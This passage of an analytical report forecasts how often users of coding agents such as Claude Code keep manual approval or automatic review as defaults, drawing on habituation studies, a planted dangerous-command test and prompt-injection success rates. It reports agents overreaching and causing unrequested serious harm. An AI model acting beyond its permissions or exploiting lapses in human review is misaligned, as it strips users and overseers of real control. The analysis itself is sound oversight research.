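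None of these conditions applies to a small firm where the founder set up the account and nobody has opened the settings since. The evidence from the Swiss businesses and Microsoft's customers suggests that 80% or more of such firms will keep the vendor's default, well above the 25% of passive users in the starting estimate. But in Claude Code, keeping the default only means that these firms let their employees choose a mode. If 80% of firms do this and 85% of their employees stay in auto mode, about 68% of all employees are there because of the vendor's default. If manual approval is the default instead and 55% of those employees keep it, the figure is 44%.

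### What the employees inherit

An administrator who picks a starting mode without locking it sets a new default for employees, who may follow it more closely than they would the vendor's. They may have to explain themselves if they switch modes and something goes wrong, and they may reasonably assume that the security team has checked the company's choice. Employees hired later may not know that the vendor's default was different.

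If an employer chooses the same mode as the vendor's default, the vendor can count an employee who stays in that mode as having kept its default, although she would have kept manual approval just as readily if her employer had chosen that. To measure how often users keep its own default, a vendor needs to separate employees whose administrator pinned a mode from those who could choose their starting mode.

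Administrators' decisions also make retention less steady. Individual users leave a default a few at a time, so the share still on it tends to change gradually, but at Garner Health one decision changed the starting mode for 550 people. A vendor with 50,000 enterprise users in 100 companies has closer to 100 independent observations than 50,000, and two or three large customers can make a forecast wrong overall even if it was right about nearly all the others.

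## Comparing with what users of coding agents have done

Claude Code started users in manual approval until August 2026, so their behaviour directly tests the prediction that they gradually abandon this default. Anthropic has published figures on mode changes, allow-rules and approvals, and other researchers have run experiments and a survey.

### From the first sessions to the 750th

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets the agent work without manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. That share rose gradually with experience, to over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Anthropic sees this as trust building steadily, but adds that some people may have been adjusting the product to suit a preference for independence.

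Anthropic's article on auto mode appeared a month after these figures, so full auto-approve probably meant that neither a person nor a second model was checking the agent's commands.

The rise fits the prediction, but people who reach 750 sessions are unusual. Even someone who signed up on the first possible day had only 152 days before Anthropic published its figures, so reaching 750 took an average of about five sessions a day. People who dislike prompts may also be more likely to use an agent that much. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 10 of the 20 and 15 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the share who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% (10 of 25), although nobody has changed a setting. This kind of selection probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but we would need data that follow the same people over time to tell how much came from users changing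 their habits.

Users who auto-approve an agent's actions can still supervise it by watching it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic measured how often users interrupted a turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced people about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving individual actions to monitoring the work as a whole. The news site The Decoder, however, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

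The increase has other possible explanations. A user who approves each command can correct the agent at the prompt, but without prompts she has to interrupt it. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is a different measure, but it suggests people step in less when the agent makes fewer mistakes.

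Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 of them. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interrupting helps keep an agent on course, but it is a poor substitute for checking commands before they run, because a harmful one may finish before the user can react.

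### Shares of users and shares of sessions

Anthropic published a second set of figures in August 2026, when it announced the new default. Some of them count users and others count sessions:

| What Anthropic counted | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approve, users with under 50 sessions | About 20% | Sessions |
| Full auto-approve, users with 750 sessions | Over 40% | Sessions |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |
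| Had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand | 49.5% | Active command-line users |
| Had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users |

The last row puts an upper limit on how many people had left manual approval unchanged. If 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again", then 38% had done neither. Some of that 38% had presumably written an allow-rule by hand, so the share who had done none of the three is at most 38% and could be much lower. It would be about 19% (0.38 × 0.505) if both percentages describe the same group of users and writing rules was unrelated to the other two habits.

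The other 62% had used a shortcut at least once, but had not necessarily given up manual approval. They include anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command and has read every other request since. Because a single use is enough to be counted, the figure tends to rise the longer people use the product.

The session figures can't fill this gap. If 99 of 100 users each started one session a week in Manual and the other user started 33 in bypass mode, a quarter of all sessions would start in bypass mode because of one person. The real distribution is surely less extreme.

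The allow-rules are stronger evidence because many of them were very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% covered a program such as Python or Node.js, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removed most of the protection. If they are percentages of users with a rule, about 24% of all users had one that broad. Either way, rules as broad as the Python one in the earlier example are common.

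An experiment suggests that people who write their own rules give up some protection even when they are thinking about safety. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) randomly assigned some participants to write a permission policy for an agent and others to approve its requests. In the first 94 usable responses, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreaching behaviour than human approval did. Only 16 of those people wrote policies, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 10 to 40 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

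### OpenAI's staff and published configuration files

OpenAI saw similar habits among its own employees. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that launches Codex without approval prompts.

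Because of Codex's sandbox, these employees had far fewer prompts to avoid than users of Claude Code in Manual. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 720 would have needed a person's approval. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions in a day would stop 72 times, twice the limit of 36 in the earlier invented example of a user who sees no value in prompts.

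By the end of April 2026, automatic review accounted for most of the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight uses far more tokens than someone who asks it for small edits, so most tokens could come from a minority of employees. Trębacz and colleagues also don't give the share for full access, the setting with no checks, so we can't tell whether people switched to automatic review from that setting or from manual approval. The figure does show that heavy users will adopt an intermediate option when they have one.

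Outside researchers can't normally see people's settings, but many projects publish an agent's configuration files along with their code. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out that some of these files record what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and what is forbidden. They suggest comparing projects that give agents a lot of autonomy with projects that supervise them closely.

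Published configuration files so far provide little evidence about how users set permissions. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found explicit permissions in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files (0.5%), compared with about 33% of the files that control automated building and testing. Soldani explains that Claude Code stores personal overrides and saved approvals in a separate local file that people don't publish with the project. Half of all users could therefore have written an allow-rule without it appearing in the published files, so the 0.5% figure doesn't show that almost nobody changes an agent's permissions.

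The same files are only weak evidence that people rarely revisit their settings. The published history of 58% of them contained only one saved version, but two-thirds of the files were less than six months old, so many owners had had little time to change them. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* also calls its permission count only indicative. The companies' own records are much more useful for forecasting retention.

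### The missing comparison group

These figures agree with the predicted direction of the default effect but can't confirm its size. At 750 sessions, fewer than 60% of Claude Code sessions still involved any manual approval. If we treat that as roughly 60% of users, the share who kept the default passively could be anywhere from zero to 60%, because with data from only one default we can't tell them apart from users who wanted manual approval.

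To narrow this range, a company would need similar users who started with a different default. Users of OpenCode, another coding agent, come close. OpenCode allows actions inside the project folder by default and prompts for approval only in a few cases, such as access to files outside the folder or files likely to contain passwords, according to Barbaste and colleagues. If few OpenCode users added approval prompts while many Claude Code users kept theirs, the default would probably explain much of the difference. But people choose which agent to install, and those who want frequent prompts may avoid OpenCode.

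We also can't tell from these figures whether the number of prompts leads people to stop approving actions manually. Anthropic counted sessions since sign-up, which groups someone who reached her fiftieth session in a week with someone who took three months. To test the prediction, it would have to compare people who had seen the same number of prompts over different lengths of time. Its data on other companies' agents hint that the number of prompts might matter. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, and one likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

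### What a 97% approval rate can show

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They evidently don't approve everything, and Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely.

That may be right, but the approval rate by itself is almost useless for measuring attention. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who catches every dangerous request and a user who catches none will differ in their approval rates by only 0.1 percentage points. People then probably reject most of the 3% of requests they turn down for reasons other than danger, such as a command that would take too long.

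OpenAI's automatic reviewer illustrates the same problem. It assesses every request that reaches it and approves about 99%, according to Trębacz and colleagues, and boredom can't explain that rate. The requests it reviews should also be riskier on average than those in Claude Code's Manual mode, because Codex has already let everything inside the sandbox go ahead.

The gap between plans and prompts may also exist because plans are easier to judge. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user knows whether she wants that. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and file comparisons give users the most information, while the most common type of approval prompt shows only a raw command on a single line. Plans are also proposals, so a user who rejects one may only be asking for a different approach.

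Even a careful reader can learn very little from some commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 problem reports it analyses, 31 involved uninformative prompts like this and 80 involved automatic approval. The reports cover only things that went wrong, so they don't show how often either leads to trouble, but they do show that users can lose work whether or not they read a prompt first.

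People also seem to approve finished code more often as they gain experience. Coding agents often submit their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a person must accept before it becomes part of the project. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed such requests repeatedly. Their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 points for Devin, and changed by 2 points or less for Codex and Cursor.

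To find out whether the reviewers or the agents had changed, the researchers looked at people who had reviewed work from more than one agent. Approval rose by 8.7 to 9.8 points for Copilot, Codex and Devin. It fell for Cursor, but that figure was based on only ten cases. The similar increases suggest that reviewers became more lenient in general. But all three agents could have improved over the same period, as most coding agents did, in which case careful reviewers would also have approved more of their work.

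### A dangerous command planted among ordinary ones

Anthropic tested how people respond to a request they ought to refuse. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

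Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points. Anthropic also found that testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This looks like habituation, the problem Fathi suspected with Vista's prompts, and it is much better evidence of it than a high approval rate. But the early figure is at least as important as the fall, because five out of six testers approved the dangerous command before they had seen many prompts. Fatigue within the session therefore can't explain most of the failures. These testers may not have understood the command, may have arrived with the habit of approving everything, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do any harm.

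The fall from 17% to 5% could also partly reflect differences between the testers, not just how many prompts they had seen. Unless the timing of the dangerous command was randomized, the testers who saw it late may have been the ones who worked fastest and read least.

People working on their own projects could be better or worse than the testers at catching dangerous commands. They have something to lose and know which files matter, but they may see hundreds of prompts a week with a deadline approaching, and they have seen far more harmless requests than anyone does in a single session. The testers' result is the best available estimate, but it could be well off for actual users.

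People caught far more in the experiment on permission policies. The 34 participants who relied on human approval each saw seven requests that went beyond what the agent should have been doing. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports that they approved 96 of these 238 requests, or 40%, and refused the rest. Seeing several suspicious requests may have put them on their guard, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one. The tasks, participants and kinds of request also differed. Catch rates therefore depend heavily on the conditions, and 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

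These measured rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier calculation for the hypothetical company, where 55 of every 100 users kept manual approval. If those 55 catch 13.6% of their dangerous requests, users would stop about 7.5% of all dangerous requests. At the 60% rate from the smaller experiment, they would stop 33%.

### What 203 developers say they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed developers about their habits. They received 583 submissions in August and September 2026 and kept 203, excluding the rest for reasons such as duplicate answers and implausibly fast completion. Claude Code was the most common agent, used by 79%, so some respondents may have been moving to its new default around the time they answered.

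The survey asked respondents how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The share who said they often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services, and 64% often did so for at least one type. People were evidently a little more careful with actions that sounded riskier.

Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance, so a company can't assume that its most careful programmers also read their permission prompts.

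Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. People who give their agents more freedom may be more likely to run into problems, or to recognise them, so the gap probably doesn't mean that learning about incidents makes people careless.

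These results need some caution. "At least one type" is a low bar, since someone who approves web searches without close review but studies every deletion would meet it. The survey also didn't ask about allow-rules, which could have removed the safest requests before anyone had to approve them. Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit and not necessarily a mistake, because many requests are familiar or harmless. The answers are also self-reported, and people may not remember how closely they reviewed a request if they barely looked at it.

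Survey respondents also rated how independently their agents worked on 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. Knowing how a person has behaved before should therefore help a forecaster more than knowing which activity she is doing.

That leaves about 70% of the variation, which includes measurement error and differences in how much freedom the same developer gives an agent for different activities. A developer may also treat testing and planning alike but supervise an agent much more closely when the stakes are higher, such as when it works on a payment system. The survey therefore doesn't contradict the accounts from Gusto and Nuro, where engineers went back to checking actions themselves for sensitive work.

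Only 27% of the developers usually used their agent's default model, and 73% said they matched the model to the difficulty of the task. This supports the earlier suggestion that developers override defaults they care about. By contrast, very few ChatGPT users had used the model menu. The developers use agents often and most pay attention to cost or usage limits, so the choice of model affects them every day.

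Wu and colleagues also found some support for Anthropic's idea that people move from approving to monitoring, since 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. But as in Anthropic's data, they mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%). Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't use more safeguards to compensate.

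### Whether weak review is a reason to replace it

Anthropic concludes that auto mode is safer than manual approval as people typically practise it. In the tester study, auto mode blocked most of the dangerous commands that people had approved. Anthropic published the study to justify changing the default, so it had an interest in the outcome, and it chose which comparisons to run.

Its other main comparison uses real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among these, 6.3% of sessions under manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, more than twice the share under auto mode. These sessions avoid the artificial setting of the tester study, but people chose their own mode. If they save manual approval for work on live systems, mistakes in those sessions will be more serious even if they review the agent's actions well. The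 safety systems may also flag the two kinds of session for different reasons.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be acting from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish, so her approvals alone don't show that she wants the system to make the same decision for her in future. This is an objection to reading the 97% as evidence that people want automatic review. It applies less to the tester study, which tests whether people catch dangerous commands, not what they want.

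A different objection is that the prompts may be unclear. When Microsoft redesigned its Windows prompts, far more people in its tests could explain them, and an agent's prompts could similarly show which files a command would change. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected file comparisons were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without close review. This is only a correlation, since careful people may do both, but it fits the finding that most testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session. Showing fewer prompts would fix the problem if it were only tiredness, but people who can't tell what a command does will still miss dangerous ones.

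This objection weakens the general case against manual approval more than the case against its current form, because a developer choosing a default today can't rely on prompts that nobody has built. But Anthropic's study compared its reviewer with one kind of prompt, so it doesn't show how automatic review would compare with better prompts, or with a system in which a model and a person both check the riskiest actions.

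An average can also hide users whom the change leaves worse off. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Cursor engineers Gomes and McPeak argue that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, but they give no figures. When a user on the company's forum objected to having Auto-review selected for him, a Cursor representative replied in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* that Auto-review was safer for most people on Allowlist, who "simply click Run", but accepted that he was not one of them. The 143 testers who stopped the dangerous command might also say that they don't simply click Run. Because developers differ so much in how they supervise their agents, a default that protects the typical user can still remove a check that a careful user was performing.

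## Making a forecast and testing it on the 2026 change of defaults

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped making manual approval the default for most Claude Code users. The change makes it possible to write down a forecast and check it later, if Anthropic or someone with access to its data counts the right people on the right dates.

### The rollout from August to November

Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed on 14 August that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans were starting in auto mode. Users who had never chosen a default got the new mode and a notice. Those who had saved a different default kept it, though some were asked once about switching. Nothing changed for teams whose administrator had pinned a mode.

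Auto mode wasn't new to all of them. Anthropic had offered it since March as something users had to turn on. Anthropic extended that option to the Pro plan in the week of 18 May, and Anthropic (2026) extended it to three cloud providers in the first week of June. These are the later steps:

| Date in 2026 | Who gets auto mode by default |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25 September | Customers of outside cloud providers, and users who have turned off telemetry (the usage data that software sends to its maker) |
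| 28 September | Every plan, including Enterprise |
| From late October | New sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team |

The September dates come from Anthropic's release log. In August the company planned to switch its remaining customers within a month, but the change for Enterprise came about three weeks late. Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before the default reaches their organisations in the Claude apps used for general office work.

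At the end of November, auto mode was still the starting mode in Claude Code on every plan, and Anthropic's *Release notes* listed no change to it that month. The rival product Cursor had made a similar change in May, while in August automatic review in Codex, another rival, was probably still opt-in. Neither Anthropic's August announcement nor its October update gives the number of users who have gone back to manual approval, so the forecasts below can't be scored yet.

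### Five minutes of prompts a day

Assume that a developer in manual approval sees 60 prompts a day, spends five seconds on each, needs two minutes to change her default (*k* = 2), and gives later days a weight of β = 0.7.

Sixty prompts a day is plausible for a regular user. Anthropic says its prompts ask developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical session has about four turns, and each user instruction leads to about ten actions. If half of those 40 actions needed approval, three sessions a day would produce 60 prompts. People used Claude Code for 20 hours a week on average, so 60 prompts a day over a five-day week would mean one every four minutes of use.

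At five seconds each, 60 prompts take 5 minutes a day. Under the switching rule, she switches as soon as she notices the choice if the daily gain is more than (1 − β)*k* = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes. If she sees no value in the prompts, she gains the full 5 minutes, more than eight times the threshold, and even 8 prompts a day would be enough to make her switch. To keep the default at 60 prompts a day, she would have to value them at 4.4 minutes a day or more.

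Some users will leave the default sooner than this forecast. The two minutes are for saving a new default in a settings file, but one keystroke changes the mode for the current session. According to Anthropic, the prompt for a shell command has also offered "Yes, and switch to auto mode" as an answer since late summer. The five seconds also exclude the time the agent sits idle while its user is away. Anthropic also found that an instruction from someone who knows the subject well leads to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. If the same share of actions needs approval, the expert sees more than twice as many prompts per instruction.

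A user who starts in automatic review has much less reason to switch. Manual approval would take her 5 more minutes a day, so she would go back to it only if she valued her own checking at more than 5.6 minutes. Mint quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who had used auto mode exclusively for months: "I couldn't imagine going back to permission prompts!" He is not a typical customer, but other people who get used to working without prompts may also come to see going back to them as a loss.

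Bypass mode is the more tempting alternative because it removes the occasional blocked action. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block. If a user runs three sessions a day and loses two minutes in each one with a block, she loses an average of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes a day, which is right at the threshold for switching. She stays if she sees any value in the review. If the reviewer blocked twice as many harmless actions, a user who saw no value in the review would switch to bypass mode.

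### How much danger makes the prompts worth reading

The value a user places on prompts depends on how dangerous she thinks the agent is. Let *h* be the chance that the agent tries something harmful on a given day, *L* the time the harm would cost her, and *e* the share of harmful requests that she catches. Compared with having no check at all, her review is worth *v* = *h* × *L* × *e* a day. With *n* prompts that take *c* each, it pays for itself when

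*h* > *nc* / (*L* × *e*)

Suppose she would lose a working day of 8 hours, or 480 minutes, to a harmful action. If she catches every harmful action, review saves her time on average when the daily chance of one is above 5/480, or about 1%, which is one every 96 working days. If she catches 13.6% of them, as the paid testers did, the chance has to be above about 7.7%, or one every 13 working days.

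Compared with automatic review, manual approval has a harder case to make. Auto mode blocked 89% of the testers' dangerous commands, and people stopped only 6 of the 1,053 commands that it would have let through. The table shows how often the agent would have to attempt something harmful for a person's own review to repay its 5 minutes:

| | With no other check | On top of automatic review |
|---|---|---|
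| She catches everything | Every 96 working days | Every 11 working days |
| She catches what the average tester did | Every 13 working days | Nearly twice a day |

These results depend on Anthropic's planted commands, and real mistakes could be easier or harder for the model to spot. They depend even more on *L*. If a mistake on live systems would waste 400 hours, a perfect reviewer's checks on top of the model's could be worthwhile even if they stopped only one harmful action about every two years. This fits Anthropic's advice, repeated in Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions*, that people should still review high-risk changes themselves.

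The same arithmetic shows when the default decides the outcome. Suppose the only choices are manual approval and no check. A user who starts with manual approval turns it off if she values it at less than 4.4 minutes a day, and a user who starts with no check switches to manual approval if she values it at more than 5.6 minutes. Anyone in between keeps the default. For someone who believes she catches 13.6% of harmful requests, that range corresponds to a believed daily chance of harm between 6.7% and 8.6%. Few people will hold a belief in such a narrow range, which is another reason to expect few passive users among developers who see 60 prompts a day.

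Hardly anyone will do these sums, because nobody knows their own *h*. If the true chance of an incident were 1% a day, 55% of users would get through 60 working days without one (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). Many of them would reasonably conclude that the agent is safe. A colleague who lost a database in her first week would conclude that the same agent is unsafe. People also overrate their own attention, so they believe they would catch a bad command and think manual approval is more valuable than it is.

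Published risk figures don't settle the question for her either. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack several agents with instructions hidden in content such as web pages, using 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against the latest Claude models in bypass mode, so a user worried only about this kind of attack might think the reviewer adds little. Automatic review made a larger difference with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with review. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterwards, which could change that result. These figures are also success rates per attempt, so a user would still need to know how often anyone attacks her.

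Her decision therefore depends on perceived risk, which comes from her own luck, what her colleagues tell her and the news. The vendor's default probably affects that perception too, if users read the default as advice.

### Estimates for 3 and 12 months

The figures in this part are this report's own estimates. A user counts as having kept the default if most of her agent's actions in the previous two weeks ran in that mode. People who have stopped using the product don't count. The estimates use the earlier formula, retention = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*, with these assumed inputs and plausible ranges:

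| | Passive users (*p*) | Others who choose automatic review | Others who choose manual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New developers, 3 months | 15% (5–25%) | 65% (50–85%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| New developers, 12 months | 10% (5–15%) | 65% (45–85%) | 15% (5–35%) |
| Office users, 3 months | 45% (30–60%) | 75% (60–90%) | 20% (5–35%) |
| Office users, 12 months | 35% (20–55%) | 75% (60–90%) | 20% (5–35%) |

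Users not counted in a row choose another setting, mostly bypass mode. At enterprise customers, an administrator first decides whether employees can choose their own setting. I assume that after 3 months, 10% of these employees have an administrator who has fixed the vendor's default and 65% are free to choose. After 12 months, I assume 15% have the default fixed and 55% are free to choose. I also assume that those who are free to choose behave like the developers.

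The results, to the nearest 5 points, are as follows:

| | Automatic review is the default: 3 months | 12 months | Manual approval is the default: 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New developers | 70% (55–90%) | 70% (50–85%) | 30% (15–55%) | 25% (10–45%) |
| Office users | 85% (70–95%) | 85% (70–95%) | 55% (35–75%) | 50% (25–70%) |
| Employees of enterprises | 55% (30–85%) | 55% (25–80%) | 30% (10–60%) | 30% (10–55%) |

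The forecast puts the share of passive users among developers low because there is evidence that frequent prompts and subject knowledge both weaken defaults. The estimate of how many choose automatic review has much weaker support. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and the use of full auto-approve grew with experience. Some of those users will probably settle for automatic review now that it is the default, but others will still want no checks. Codex's internal users moved much of their work to automatic review when it was available, which suggests that it appeals to heavy users, though OpenAI's staff aren't a random sample of developers.

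The estimate for manual approval is only 30%, even though about 80% of new users' sessions in the older data did not use full auto-approve, for two reasons. First, those sessions could have been in any of several modes, including one that accepts file edits automatically. Second, most of those users had no automatic review to switch to, while a new user in manual approval today sees that option inside the prompt. If these reasons matter less than assumed, the true figure will be near the top of the range.

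Office users get a higher estimate because they see fewer prompts and are less likely to know the setting exists. The ranges for this group are wide because the evidence comes mainly from financial and health decisions, along with thermostats and tariffs. The ranges also depend on the reviewer seldom blocking ordinary office work. If it often stopped people from sending routine emails, they would soon learn where the setting is.

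For enterprises, almost all of the uncertainty is about what administrators will do. Most business customers of Microsoft and the Swiss electricity suppliers kept the default, but if administrators at a few large companies pin their own mode, a vendor's figure could move from one end of the range to the other within a month.

### What would move the estimates

Manual approval should hold much better if prompts became rare. Handling 5 prompts a day would take 25 seconds, or about 0.4 minutes, which is below the 0.6-minute threshold, so a user with β = 0.7 would stay in manual approval even if she saw no value in it. If the alternative is no check, a user who starts without one would adopt manual approval only if she valued it at more than about 1 minute a day. At a 13.6% catch rate, anyone who puts the daily chance of harm below 1.6% would therefore keep whichever setting she was given. Far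 more people probably put it below 1.6% than between 6.7% and 8.6%. If 40% of developers were passive instead of 15%, the estimate for manual approval after 3 months would rise from about 30% to 50%.

Anthropic is already trying this kind of design in another product. Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude* describes Claude Duet, an assistant that works in the background and asks before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes data. Users can understand these actions and may care about them, so they have more reason to value these prompts than a request to run an unfamiliar command.

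A public incident could raise or lower retention. Suppose automatic review lets an agent delete a well-known company's database. More developers would notice the setting, and some would go back to approving actions themselves. If that cut the passive share to 10% and the share of other developers choosing automatic review from 65% to 50%, retention after 3 months would fall from about 70% to 55%. If a tired engineer had instead approved the command herself, automatic review might gain users. Either effect could fade within a few months, so an incident just before a count would probably affect it more than one at the start of the year.

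The vendor may also withdraw a default before users change it. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, describes a release of 1 July 2026 that let the agent carry on if the user hadn't answered its question within 60 seconds. Version 2.1.200 made the agent wait by default again and made the timer opt-in (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*). Similarly, Anthropic made some scripted runs start in auto mode in late September, but by late November newer versions started them in Manual again. Forecasters should therefore specify which default a 12-month forecast assumes and what happens to the forecast if the company changes that default.

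### Randomly assigning new accounts

A vendor could test these estimates by randomly assigning new accounts to start with manual approval, automatic review, or a screen on which the user must choose. The vendor should also randomise the order of the options on that screen, since people may favour whatever comes first.

The company would then record each user's mode after 90 and 365 days. The number of users it needs depends on the smallest difference it wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two retention rates *P*₁ and *P*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

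(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*P*₁(1 − *P*₁) + *P*₂(1 − *P*₂)] / (*P*₁ − *P*₂)²

For rates of 50% and 55%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560, so 1,600 users per group leaves a small margin. A few dozen users per group would be enough to detect the 40-point gap forecast for developers. The larger groups are needed to detect smaller differences, such as whether people who start in automatic review use it more than those who had to choose. If a quarter of users stop using the product before the count, the company needs to start with about 2,130 per group to have 1,600 left.

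For enterprise customers, the company would have to assign whole organisations instead of individuals, because colleagues share an administrator. Employees of the same organisation tend to end up in the same mode, so the test needs more people. With *m* employees per organisation and a correlation of ρ between colleagues, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For 50 employees and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the factor is 15.7. Each group then needs about 25,000 employees in 500 organisations, which only the largest vendors could manage.

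Besides recording which setting people use, the trial should measure whether they still read the prompts. The company could tell participants that it will sometimes show a harmless test request that looks dangerous, then count how many of these they refuse. The warning would make them more careful than usual, so the result would be an upper estimate of their attention. The company should also measure damage and completed work in each group. Anthropic reports that teams that adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, but those users had chosen it themselves. Random assignment would show how much of that difference the mode caused.

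The forecast for developers is wrong about how many keep automatic review if the share still using it after 3 months is outside 55–90%. It is more seriously wrong if developers keep manual approval at least as often as automatic review, or if heavy users leave manual approval no faster than light users.

### Comparing plans that switched at different times

Without a randomised trial, the staggered rollout is the best substitute. From 14 August until 25 September, new users on Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, while users on Enterprise plans, the API and outside cloud providers still started in Manual, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* set out just before the next switch. An analyst could compare accounts opened before and after 14 August in both sets of plans. Suppose these shares were using auto mode two weeks after opening their account (the figures are invented):

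| | Opened before 14 August | Opened after 14 August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Team | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Enterprise and API | 15% | 25% | 10 points |

The 10-point rise among customers whose default didn't change reflects other causes, such as news coverage or better models. Subtracting it leaves 50 points as the estimated effect of the new default. The analyst could then check whether auto mode use jumped among new Enterprise users after 28 September, when they got the same default.

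There are good reasons to doubt the comparison's assumption that both sets of customers would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Enterprise customers have administrators who can turn auto mode off. On 7 August, Anthropic also stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for the extra tokens that the reviewer uses in Claude Code, but customers on the other plans had to wait. The 50 points would therefore include the effects of this price cut and of the announcement, which told people that auto mode was safer. If the button for switching to auto mode appeared in Enterprise users' prompts during those six weeks, it would have raised their use of auto mode and made the default look weaker than it was.

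The window is also only 42 days long. An account opened on 10 September had two weeks before other customers began to switch, so the comparison can test a forecast for the first few weeks but not for 3 or 12 months. After September, the only coding customers who still start in Manual are unusual ones, such as organisations with the health-privacy configuration.

Later rollouts could provide similar comparisons for office users and administrators. Individual and Team users of the Claude apps were due to get auto mode before Enterprise users. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026) reports that a combined chat and agent product was off in existing organisations but due to turn on by default on 16 November. Anthropic also planned to turn on a new version of projects by default for eligible Team organisations from 9 December, unless an owner chose "Keep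 disabled". Although neither is an autonomy setting, the share of organisations that refused them would show how often administrators act on a notice about an AI feature, one of the least certain inputs in the enterprise forecast.

### Mistakes that would spoil the count

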